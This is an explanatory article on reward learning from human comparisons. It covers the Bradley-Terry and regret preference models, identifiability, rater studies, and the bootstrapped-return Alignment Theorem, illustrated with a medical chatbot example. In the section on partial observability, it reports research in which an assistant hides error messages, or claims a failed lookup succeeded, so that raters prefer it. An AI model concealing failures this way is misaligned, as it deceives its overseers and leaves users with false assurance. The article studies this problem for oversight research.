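# Preference learning from raters who cannot identify the best response

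## Learning from comparisons, and how raters can fall short

Preference learning trains AI systems on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for what they want, such as a helpful answer or a properly cleaned table. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies have used to turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of the people who make these judgements, called raters, are contractors with no training in the subject, and even specialists now judge answers that their colleagues could not have written. It is unclear what a system learns from raters who cannot identify the best answer.

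### From a choice to a trained system

Suppose a 72-year-old man tells a chatbot that he has had a headache for two weeks and that his jaw aches when he chews. The chatbot writes two answers. Answer A tells him to see his doctor within the week and ask for blood tests. Answer B explains tension headaches, suggests rest and a mild painkiller, and is longer and warmer. A rater with no medical training reads both and picks one. Her pick is a comparison, and she gives no score or reasons with it.

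*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the process around that pick into three steps. Developers first collect many comparisons. They then train a reward model, usually a second neural network, to give each output a numerical score, so that the outputs raters picked tend to score higher. Finally, the AI system produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the system towards outputs that score well. No person needs to read these new outputs. Developers often add a penalty to keep the system from drifting too far from its starting point, and they can repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons.

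The version now in general use goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and said which they preferred. A typical pair took them three to five seconds. Between half an hour and five hours of these comparisons was enough to teach most of the tasks. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. The researchers asked for comparisons because, in some domains, people found them easier to give than scores.

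Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors through a screening test. The contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its outputs for the same prompt (a ranking of four outputs contains six comparisons). The reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the outputs of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

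### Turning choices into numbers

A choice is not a number, so the reward model needs some assumption about how what a rater wants produces the choices she makes. Such an assumption is a preference model. It starts from a reward function, written r, which gives every output a score for how well it serves what the rater wants. Nobody observes r directly. The usual way to connect it to choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

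P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If answer A is worth 2 and answer B is worth 1, the gap is 1 and the rater picks A about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 raises that to 95%, and with a gap of zero the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. When the outputs are clips of behaviour, called segments, Christiano and colleagues add up the reward at each step of a segment and put the totals into the formula.

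Fitting the reward model means running the formula backwards. For each recorded comparison, the current reward model implies some probability that the rater would choose as she did. The cross-entropy loss penalises the model according to how improbable it made the actual choice:

loss = − Σ [ m · log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − m) · log P(B preferred to A) ]

The sum runs over all comparisons, and m is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if she chose B and ½ if she called it a tie. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, a choice of A adds 0.31 to the loss (using natural logarithms) and a choice of B adds 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the loss is smallest when the gap between the scores is almost exactly 1, so how much raters disagree determines the size of the gap.

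The formula assumes that raters almost never make mistakes when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. Even with this correction, the loss does not depend on whether a rater chose correctly, so a reward model that perfectly fits its data will predict raters' choices, including their mistakes.

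### States, actions and values

A man who wants to walk to a railway station as quickly as possible can illustrate some terms from reinforcement learning. His state is where he is standing, an action is the turning he takes next, and his policy is the rule by which he picks a turning at each corner. Each minute of walking has a reward of −1. The state value of a corner is the total reward still to come if he takes the best route from there, so a corner ten minutes from the station by the shortest route has a value of −10. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more total reward from any state.

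For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and an action is the next reply. Many exchanges end after one reply, leaving little future to value. Agents that browse, write code or run for hours are more like the walker.

### Three things a rater may lack

The symptoms of the man with the headache fit giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness. Doctors who suspect it start treatment at once, so the best answer would tell him to get medical care today. Neither A nor B does that, although A is clearly better because it at least sends him to a doctor. A rater comparing them may lack any of three things, which discussions of RLHF often conflate.

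The rater may not see everything the chatbot did. Suppose answer B says that the chatbot has checked the man's regular medicines against the painkiller, when in fact the lookup failed. The rater sees only the reply, so B looks careful. This problem is called partial observability. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work through a similar case, in which an assistant installing software can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. A rater who takes the absence of error messages as a good sign will prefer the run with the hidden error. The researchers also point out that people already rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it has read. Medical training would not help the rater, because even a pharmacist could not tell from the reply that the lookup had failed. The rater would need to see the log, which would show the failure even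 to a layperson.

A rater may also see everything and still be unable to judge it. Even with the complete log, she may not know that jaw pain on chewing changes what a headache means in an older person, so she picks B because it is fuller and kinder. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a mathematical proof, which a person can read in full without being competent to say whether it is correct. Casper and colleagues regard this as the deeper problem. They think better methods could address partial observability within RLHF, but that RLHF cannot fully overcome the difficulty of judging hard tasks. They note that the boundary between the two problems is not perfectly sharp, because a rater without the time or attention to read what is in front of her has in effect not seen it.

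*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) claims that crowds of non-specialists label simple images well but cannot reliably judge whether health advice is clinically appropriate. The experimental evidence is more mixed. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians grade GPT-3's answers to patients' questions, then showed laypeople a mixture of these and doctors' answers without saying which was which. Participants called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' own, and the difference between the last two was not significant. Laypeople thus accepted answers that physicians had doubted about as often as they accepted doctors' answers, though the model is old and "low accuracy" covered answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate.

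Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found in *But it sounded confident* that laypeople did rather better. They asked 115 people about fifteen pieces of chatbot advice, five of them inaccurate. In all five cases more people rejected the bad advice than accepted it, but the margin varied a great deal. Only 11% accepted the bad advice on heartburn, while 36% accepted the bad advice on a headache with visual disturbance and 42% rejected it. The researchers decided which advice was inaccurate without having a clinician check. They had also asked an AI tool to produce inaccurate advice on purpose, whereas the weak answers in Shekar's experiment were not deliberately wrong, which may explain why those answers were harder to spot.

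Neither experiment asked people to choose between two answers. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* summarises a study that comes closer, by Kim and colleagues, on answers to questions about sleep. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers more helpful than those of sleep specialists, while professionals found the specialists' answers more helpful. If the professionals were right, a reward model fitted to the laypeople's preferences would have learned the wrong order, and adding more laypeople who made the same mistake would have reinforced the error.

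Finally, a rater may correctly rank two outputs without knowing what the best one would be. Suppose she picks A. She has seen all there was to see, and she is right that a visit to the doctor beats rest and painkillers, but she doesn't know that a week may be too long to wait. She could not say how far A falls short of the best answer, and she might guess that it does not fall short at all.

Experts can be in this position too. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and access to the internet but not to AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above the physicians'. So the panel could apparently rank answers that were better than those physicians had written under these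 conditions. The exercise cannot show how much better an answer could still be, or whether the panel would recognise that answer.

### Models that pass their raters

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Definitions differ in emphasis. Casper and colleagues stress the supervisor's limited resources, while Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) focuses on systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the problem as getting a reliable reward signal for training when the supervisor is scarce, limited or less capable than the system.

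In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike described the task as choosing between two labels when nobody has access to the true one. He thought this was not yet a problem for ordinary chatbots, because people hired to read answers from ChatGPT or Claude could usually tell whether they were good. He expected that to change, and he saw that checking the raters would then become harder too, because the usual check is to pay someone more expert for better labels, and at some point no such person exists.

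Models quickly overtook physicians on HealthBench, an OpenAI test that grades answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors could still improve the answers of September 2024's models by editing them, but by April 2025 GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians without such editing. On a later version for clinical work, OpenAI's product scored 59.0 and physicians' answers scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Since physicians wrote the criteria, the scores measure how well an answer covers what physicians thought to ask for, and an answer that went beyond their knowledge might not score any higher.

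### Why not knowing the best answer might be harmless

Raters give bad labels when they miss a failed lookup or misread a symptom. It is much less clear that there is a problem when a rater ranks two answers correctly but does not know of a third, better one. Comparisons were originally appealing because people can recognise good behaviour they could not demonstrate, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the rewards of the two answers being compared, r(A) and r(B).

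Lang and colleagues recount a 2023 result by Skalse and colleagues for raters who see everything and choose according to the formula. The probabilities of these raters' choices across all possible pairs determine the total reward of every course of behaviour, up to a constant that makes no difference. They therefore also determine the optimal policy, without any rater having to name it. Suppose answer C, which sends the man for care today, is worth 4. A rater who would never have thought of C should still pick it over A 88% of the time once she sees the two side by side.

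In practice she might not, because she may find C alarmist and prefer the calmer advice to see a doctor this week. Not knowing the best answer did no harm while that answer was absent, but it leaves her unable to judge once the answer appears, and training is meant to produce better answers.

A less obvious difficulty is knowing what raters are comparing. Suppose two clips each show two minutes of the man's journey to the station, one with him heading towards it and the other away. Both add up to −2, so from those totals the formula predicts that raters are equally likely to choose either. Most people would prefer the clip in which he gets closer, but to do so they have to know where the station is. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters judge a segment by its regret, which is how far it falls short of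 the best possible decisions. They acknowledge that this assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, which will be less true where people have less expertise. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, find the assumption untenable in many applications, since one reason to build AI systems is to help with decisions that people cannot make well. If raters do compare regret, every choice they make depends partly on their idea of the best course, even when neither clip shows it.

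## Two accounts of what a preference measures: reward and regret

The regret model uses ordinary comparisons. A developer who adopts it shows raters the same pairs of segments, records the same choices and minimises the same loss as one who adopts the reward account. But she assumes that raters judge each segment by its distance from the best possible decisions rather than by the reward within it. The same choices can point to different goals under the two assumptions.

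### The two formulas

Most work on RLHF follows Christiano and colleagues in comparing the sum of the rewards within each segment, known as its partial return:

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = logistic(partial return of 1 − partial return of 2)

The regret model keeps the logistic function and replaces the sum:

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = logistic(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

The segments swap places because a lower regret is better.

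Regret is easy to work out when nothing happens by chance. Write V*(s) for the value of state s. The regret of a single step is then

V*(state before) − [reward for the step + V*(state after)]

For the best available step this is zero, because the value of a state is just the reward for the best next step plus the value of the state it leads to. For any other step it is the amount of reward that the step threw away. Adding up two steps, with rewards r0 and r1, that pass through states s0, s1 and s2 gives

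V*(s0) − r0 − V*(s1) + V*(s1) − r1 − V*(s2)

The two V*(s1) terms cancel. In a longer segment every intermediate value cancels in the same way, which leaves

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

Both clips start with the man ten minutes from the station, where the state value is −10, and both have a partial return of −2. In the clip where he walks toward the station, he ends up eight minutes away, so his regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. In the other he ends up twelve minutes away, so his regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. He has lost two minutes walking the wrong way and will lose two more walking back. The partial return model predicts that raters will split evenly between the clips, while the regret model predicts that they will choose the one where he walks toward the station with probability logistic(4 − 0), or about 98%. Knox and colleagues make the same point with a small grid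 in which every step has a reward of −1.

The starting position matters too. In another of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but not yet hitting it. The other starts with a car about to crash and shows it escaping with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward during the clips, so the first clip has the higher partial return. The second has the lower regret because the car did as well as it could from a bad position, and the researchers suspect that most people would prefer that clip.

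The two models make identical predictions if both segments start from the same state, both run until the task is over, and nothing happens by chance. The start values then cancel and the end values are zero, leaving only the partial returns. Two complete answers to the same question come close to this case, so the choice between the models has mattered less for chatbots than for robots.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

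Chance complicates the formula, because a good decision can turn out badly. Suppose one doctor immediately treats the man with the headache for giant cell arteritis, and tests later show that he never had it. Another doctor sends a similar patient home with painkillers, and the patient happens to recover. Given what both doctors knew, the first made the better decision, even though the second patient had the better outcome because he avoided some unpleasant drugs.

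Knox and colleagues want every optimal decision to have a regret of zero, however it turns out. They therefore define regret in general through the optimal advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of the best action available:

regret = − (sum of the optimal advantages of the actions in the segment)

The value of an action is an average over everything that could follow from it, so it doesn't depend on what actually followed. The first doctor's regret is zero whether the tests come back positive or negative. As *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains, the partial return model treats every preference as a preference about outcomes, while the regret model can also account for preferences about decisions. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, and that their training and how they are asked can affect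 which way they judge.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

A preference model is identifiable if unlimited comparisons generated by it are enough to determine which behaviour is optimal. In their definition, Knox and colleagues assume that every possible pair of segments of a given length appears infinitely often and that the raters follow the model exactly. The developer then picks the reward function with the lowest loss. This need not be the raters' true reward function, but it must have the same optimal policies.

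The regret model passes this test. A segment's regret is never negative, and it is zero only if every action in the segment was optimal. Raters who follow the model choose the segment with the lower regret more than half the time, so with enough comparisons the developer can rank all the segments by regret, with the optimal ones tied at the top. The top segments contain every optimal action and no others, so the developer can use them to identify the optimal actions in each state. Any reward function that correctly predicts the raters' choices must produce the same ranking, and therefore the same optimal policies. The proof holds whether or not the raters sometimes choose at random.

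The developer identifies the best behaviour from what raters rank highest, so the theorem only covers raters who can already recognise it.

The partial return model has no such guarantee. It can fail when raters make no random slips and always choose the segment with the higher partial return. Suppose an agent can play safe, for a reward of 0, or take a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should play safe. Raters can see three different clips, which show the safe choice, a win and a loss. Whether the prize is 11 or 9, they prefer the win to the safe choice and the safe choice to the loss. If the true prize is 11, a reward function with a prize of 9 will therefore fit every comparison perfectly, and an agent trained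 on it will wrongly play safe.

Raters who follow the regret model give different answers in the two cases. With a prize of 11, gambling is the right decision, so the gamble has a regret of 0 whether it wins or loses, and the safe choice has a regret of 0.5. These raters therefore prefer a losing gamble to the safe choice. With a prize of 9, they prefer the safe choice to the gamble, even when the gamble wins.

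Random slips help the partial return model in principle, because raters slip less often when the gap is larger. The two formulas give these probabilities:

| Model and choice | Prize of 11 | Prize of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return: win over safe | 99.998% | 99.988% |
| Partial return: safe over loss | 99.995% | 99.995% |
| Regret: win over safe | 62% | 38% |
| Regret: loss over safe | 62% | 38% |

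On the partial return model, a rater would pick the safe clip over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11 and about once in 8,000 if it were 9. Smaller rewards would make the difference easier to detect, but the developer would still have to trust that people's mistakes follow the formula exactly. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on the precise shape of the noise "an undesirable crutch".

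Raters who judge by regret are more informative because their judgments take more knowledge and calculation. To prefer a gamble that lost to the safe choice, a rater has to know the odds and both amounts, work out the average payoff, and disregard the outcome she has just watched. A rater who judges by partial return only has to see that a win is better than nothing.

The same failure can occur without any gambling. In an example adapted from another of the researchers' examples, an agent can finish at once through an exit with a penalty of 10, or take two ordinary steps to finish elsewhere. Raters compare clips of one step each, and they always prefer an ordinary step to the exit, whether the penalty for an ordinary step is 4 or 6. If it is 4, the longer route is better because its total penalty is only 8. If it is 6, the total is 12 and the exit is better. The raters' comparisons are the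 same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which route is better.

Tasks that vary in length cause a different problem, which random slips do not solve even in principle. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the partial returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the partial return model predicts the same choices, even though the best behaviour may change completely. If each minute of the walk to the station earned +1 instead of −1, the man would do best never to arrive. The regret model predicts different choices for these two reward functions, because arriving would now count as a mistake.

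Researchers commonly avoid this by making every attempt at a task last the same amount of time. Knox and colleagues suggest treating everything after the end of a task as earning zero reward, and showing raters some clips that end early. They consider this fix imperfect because people may care about what happens afterwards. For example, a driver who finishes one delivery early may be free to start another.

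Finally, if preferences measure partial return, comparing clips of a single step cannot show how much a rater cares about later rewards. Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose an agent can have 5 now, or nothing now and 8 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 7.2 and the agent should wait. With a factor of 0.5, it is worth 4 and the agent should take the 5. The partial returns of the single steps are 5, 0 and 8 in both cases, so comparing them cannot determine the discount factor. Regret depends on the value of what comes next, and therefore on the discount factor, even for a single step.

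These failures seem to contradict the result by Skalse and colleagues, in which the choices of raters who follow the partial return formula determine the optimal policy, but the two results rest on different assumptions. According to Knox and colleagues, the earlier work assumes a known discount factor and zero reward after a task ends, which removes two of the three problems. It also uses how often raters choose each option, and these frequencies are uninformative if raters never make mistakes. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) accepts that the regret model has better identifiability properties. All of these results concern raters who follow one model exactly, and people might follow neither.

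### What people preferred in a delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues needed raters whose reward function they already knew. They recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves one square at a time around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50, and both end the game. An ordinary square costs $1 in petrol and a brick one $2, a coin adds $1, and a roadblock takes away $1. The participants drove the van on several practice maps, then twice on the map used in the study. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most showing three moves. They could choose either clip, call the two the same, or say they could not tell.

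The researchers discarded the answers of 58 people who did badly on a test of the rules, and of 35 more who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

The regret model predicted these preferences better. Its average loss on choices not used for fitting was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave a probability of just over 56% to the choice a person made, while partial return gave 54% and guessing gives 50%. The improvement is clear, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Adding an allowance for random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, improved neither model's fit.

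Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more. The researchers also fitted a model that gave each part of the regret formula its own weight. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the weight on the value of the final position was 0.94 and the weight on the value of the starting position was −0.53. Under the regret model, these two weights would be 1 and −1. Under the partial return model, both would be zero. This suggests that people cared nearly as much about where the van ended up as about what it earned on the way, but adjusted for its starting position only about half as much as the regret model predicts.

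People in this game evidently looked ahead. According to Marklund and Van Roy, Christiano and colleagues had already seen a hint of this when they fitted the partial return model and the resulting reward functions gave reward for rewards that were still to come.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found the same pattern. The researchers tried to train raters to follow one model or the other, and also recruited comparison groups they did not try to influence. Three of these comparison groups, each of nine or ten people, played games with no element of chance. A rule that always picks the segment with lower regret matched 69% to 73% of their choices, while one that picks the segment with higher partial return matched 54% to 60%. If anything, the practice beforehand favoured partial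 return, because it showed people their running score.

It is less certain that people judge decisions rather than outcomes. Nothing in the original game happens by chance, so a van's regret is how much its prospects have worsened, counting what it has earned. A rater who looks only at results would therefore make the same choices as one who looks only at decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues separated the two by adding tunnels that send the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the map. Among ten people whom they did not try to influence, a rule based on how much the van's prospects had improved matched 67.8% of choices, and a rule based on regret matched 65.9%. With so few people and such a small gap, either could be the better description. The clearest theoretical advantage of regret, in the gamble with a prize of 11 or 9, depends on people rewarding good decisions that turn out badly,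 which these experiments do not establish.

### From preferences to driving

A preference model may fit people's choices better without leading to better behaviour, so Knox and colleagues also trained driving policies. This is harder with regret, because the computer has to calculate how well the van could do from each square under every candidate reward function, which amounts to solving the whole task again each time. To save time, the researchers prepared a library of policies that were optimal for other reward functions and used the best of these to estimate each state value. They removed any policy that was also optimal for the true reward function, so that the library would not already contain a solution. The method also requires knowing how the van moves around the map.

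They first tested each model on 100 randomly generated maps, using artificial raters whose preferences followed that model exactly. They counted driving as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9, on a scale where 0 is moving at random and 1 is the best possible. After 300 comparisons, the regret model had reached that level on 97 maps and the partial return model on 86. The regret model did better with every amount of data they tried. On ten maps where entering certain squares gave a reward of either 1,000 or −50, with equal probability, the regret model succeeded on all ten and the partial return model on none, much as the example of the gamble suggests.

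Partial return did better with longer clips, and at 20 moves the two models performed about equally well. One likely reason is that a longer clip shows more of the consequences, so the value of the final position adds less.

When trained on about 180 or more of the human preferences, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model nearly always did slightly better. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often.

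The partial return model did this well only with data from a second round of collection, which the researchers carried out solely to improve its results. This round supplied about a fifth of the data. Using only the first round, the partial return model scored −12.7, far worse than moving at random, while the regret model scored 0.999. The second round helped because it included clips that end early. Without them, nothing in the data showed whether an extra move was good or bad in itself, which is the same problem that arises with tasks of variable length.

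Much of the regret model's advantage therefore came from a weakness in the partial return model that a developer can partly repair by choosing the right clips. When the researchers tested the reward functions learned from people's preferences on 100 new maps, they found no significant difference between the models. Even so, partial return did not significantly outperform regret in any test on human data. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites the delivery study as its reason for not simulating human labels from the partial returns of short segments.

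### Recognising good behaviour without knowing the best

According to *SP3O* (2026), which presents a method for training agents on comparisons without a reward model, the regret model's main assumption is that raters know or can estimate the optimal advantage of each action. The paper proposes a measure intermediate between partial return and regret, which might require raters to know less. Knox and colleagues compare their reliance on raters who recognise optimal behaviour to imitation learning, in which a system copies demonstrations by people who must be good at the task.

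They designed the delivery game to make this assumption somewhat harder to meet. Bad driving is easy to spot, but the best route from most squares is hard to work out, because a detour to collect a coin or avoid brick may not be worth the petrol. The participants must sometimes have preferred a worse clip to an optimal one. The regret model still predicted their choices better than partial return did, and it produced policies that were close to optimal.

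The assumption therefore does not have to hold exactly. A person who could not plan the best route can often tell that one van is making progress and another is wasting petrol, and for most comparisons that is enough. The logistic formula also allows for mistakes between clips with similar regret. If two clips have regrets of 0 and 1, it gives the worse one a 27% chance of being chosen. As long as people make mistakes mainly when the clips are close, and those mistakes do not all favour the same kind of clip, their other choices can still be enough to fit a good reward function.

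This is encouraging for the non-specialist who sees that a doctor's appointment is better than rest and painkillers but does not know the best answer. She is like the participant who sees which van is getting closer.

However, the participants had a great deal of help that the rater reading about a headache lacks. The researchers had told them what everything on the map was worth in dollars and let them practise on the same map. They could see the destination and every obstacle, so they could estimate the value of a position by counting squares. To judge how good a position each answer leaves the patient in, the rater has to know most of what a doctor would need to know to write the best answer: which diseases could cause his symptoms, how likely each one is, and what a week's delay would do.

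The answers also came from a selected group. The researchers discarded 93 of the 143 people they recruited, including everyone who failed to avoid the worst outcome in the game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues likewise discarded about half the recruits in two of the later comparison groups. Such screening is sensible in a study of how people who understand a task express their preferences, but it leaves open how well the regret model describes people who don't understand the task. A developer could screen medical raters in the same way, using cases that doctors have already settled, but nobody could write such a test for questions that experts can't answer.

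Simulated raters can hide the same difficulty. When a researcher generates comparisons from the true reward function, the simulated rater has knowledge that a person may lack, whichever preference model the researcher uses.

The regret model may also perform worse than the partial return model when raters don't choose the way it assumes. Knox and colleagues fitted each model to choices generated by the other. The regret model fitted to partial return choices produced worse driving than the partial return model fitted to regret choices. They did not find this worrying, because people do not seem to choose by partial return. But raters who misjudge expert questions may depart from the regret model in other ways, which are hard to observe in a game with known rules and visible goals.

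The most serious departure would be a mistake that raters share. Suppose all the raters wrongly believe that the station is behind the man walking to it. They will almost always prefer the clip in which he walks away from the station. A developer who has the correct map and assumes that the raters have it too will conclude that they do not want him to reach the station. Marklund and Van Roy show that recovering a reward function through regret requires the raters' beliefs to be correct. They propose replacing regret with the bootstrapped return, which adds to the partial return the rater's own estimate, right or wrong, of the reward still to come.

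## Raters with mistaken beliefs about what will happen next

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the problem with a robot that has to find treasure on a small grid. The rater wants it to get there quickly, and each step reduces the reward by 1. In clip A, the robot takes one step to the left edge of the grid. In clip B, it takes two steps to the right, towards the treasure. A rater who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers B. A rater who believes the grid wraps round, so a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers A because she thinks the robot is now next to the treasure.

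### A plan mistaken for a goal

Suppose the grid is a row of seven squares, with treasure worth 10 in the seventh. The robot starts in the second square and ends in the first in clip A and the fourth in clip B. If the walls are solid, it needs six more steps to reach the treasure after A and three more after B, so the reward still to come is 10 − 6 = 4 after A and 10 − 3 = 7 after B. Including the steps already taken, the total is −1 + 4 = 3 for A and −2 + 7 = 5 for B. A rater who believes the walls are solid will pick B with probability logistic(5 − 3), or 88%.

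A rater who believes the grid wraps around thinks one more step left will reach the treasure, so she values A at −1 + 9 = 8. She still values B at 5, so she picks A 95% of the time. She thinks A has a regret of 0 and B has a regret of 3.

Now suppose a developer knows that the walls are solid, adopts the regret model and assumes that the rater also knows about the walls. The developer can then explain the rater's choice only by what she wants. A coin worth 5 at the left edge would explain this one comparison exactly, because it would raise A from 3 to 8 and leave B at 5.

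More comparisons do not correct the mistake. If the rater judges every clip by regret, unlimited comparisons reveal how good she thinks each move is. In the first square, she thinks that stepping left is the best move and that turning back would have a regret of 2. Any reward function that fits her choices must therefore make stepping left the best move from that square, even though the wall stops the robot. Because the developer has mistaken the rater's plan for the rater's goal, a robot trained on this reward function will walk to the left edge and push against the wall forever, receiving a true reward of −1 per step.

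The example assumes that the rater keeps believing in the wrap even if she sees the robot bump into the wall. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that a fuller model could let raters revise their beliefs as they watch.

### Adding the rater's own expectations

Their solution is to score each clip by its bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(final state)

Here V is the rater's own estimate of the reward still to come, which may be inaccurate. The developer does not calculate it from a map. In reinforcement learning, a "bootstrapped" total is one that relies partly on an estimate. The rest of the preference model stays the same.

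The rater may have chosen A because she wants something at the left edge, or because she expects something good to follow from being there. The developer can use other comparisons to distinguish these explanations, because a reward counts whenever the robot collects it, while V counts only once, at the end of the clip.

Suppose one clip takes the robot from the second square to the first, back to the second and on to the third. Another takes it from the second to the third, the fourth and back to the third. Both clips last three steps and end in the same square, so the rater expects the same future after each, whatever she believes about the walls. If the left edge held a coin she wanted, she would prefer the first clip. Since she has no preference, the developer can infer that she valued the edge only for what she thought would happen next.

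The table gives the scores of A and B for both kinds of rater. Lower is better for regret, and higher is better for the other two scores.

| Score | A and B, if she believes in solid walls | A and B, if she believes the grid wraps | Do beliefs influence the choice? | Must beliefs be correct to recover the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 and −2 | −1 and −2 | No | No |
| Regret | 2 and 0 | 0 and 3 | Yes | Yes |
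| Bootstrapped return | 3 and 5 | 8 and 5 | Yes | No |

Partial return avoids the problem of mistaken beliefs only by assuming that raters do not look ahead, and there is further evidence that they do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare pairs of clips of a self-driving car, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, while another watched it drift across lanes and crash. The people who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that had watched no video. The analysis counted only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

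These participants had different expectations of the driver, but a rater's picture of the future also includes the road. Dandekar and colleagues also simulated the effects of wrong expectations, using a regret-based training method and a small grid with cliffs. An agent that never moved at random scored 7.92 when the simulated rater expected no random moves, and 3.49 when the rater expected one move in ten to be random. When half the agent's moves were random, it scored −7.36 with a rater who knew this and −8.45 with one who expected no random moves, because the agent trained with the mistaken rater had learned to walk too close to the cliffs. But accurate expectations were not always best. When one move in ten was random, the agent scored 1.47 with a rater who knew this and 3.11 with one who expected no random moves.

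### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that bootstrapped return can separate a rater's goals from her beliefs if two axioms hold. The first is that some reward function expresses her preferences between whole futures, so that she prefers the future with the higher expected total reward. The second is that she has beliefs, possibly mistaken, about what happens after a clip ends, including what the robot will do and how the world will respond. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the whole future she imagines unfolding from it.

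The Alignment Theorem has two parts:

1. Some reward function and some set of value estimates, combined as a bootstrapped return, reproduce all the rater's preferences between clips.
2. Whenever such a pair reproduces those preferences, its reward function ranks whole futures as she does.

The developer therefore does not need to find out what the rater believes. Any pair that fits all the rater's preferences will contain a suitable reward function.

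The proof works because the rater's beliefs change the inferred reward only by a constant. The futures in the theorem never end, so their total rewards may be infinite. Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by subtracting from each reward the average reward per step that the rater expects in the long run. If she expects 0.8, a reward of 1 counts as 0.2 and a reward of 0 counts as −0.8. A clip's score is the sum of these differences within the clip, plus the sum she expects afterwards.

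Her beliefs enter this score in two places. They determine what she expects afterwards, which goes into V, and they determine the average of 0.8. A rater with the same goal and different beliefs might expect an average of 0.5, so that the same two steps count as 0.5 and −0.5. The gap between them is still 1. Subtracting the same number from every step cannot change which endless future is better, because both futures lose the same amount at each step. (It could do so if one future stopped early, which is why an added constant causes trouble in tasks of varying length.)

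The proof must also show that no substantially different reward function fits the same preferences. It uses clips that end in the same state, so that the value estimates cancel. One can measure how good a step is by having the rater compare a long run of that step with long clips that mix the best and worst possible steps. If her preference switches when the mixture contains 60% best steps, the step's reward lies 60% of the way from the worst to the best. Comparisons like this determine the reward function except for its scale and the constant, neither of which affects her ranking of endless futures.

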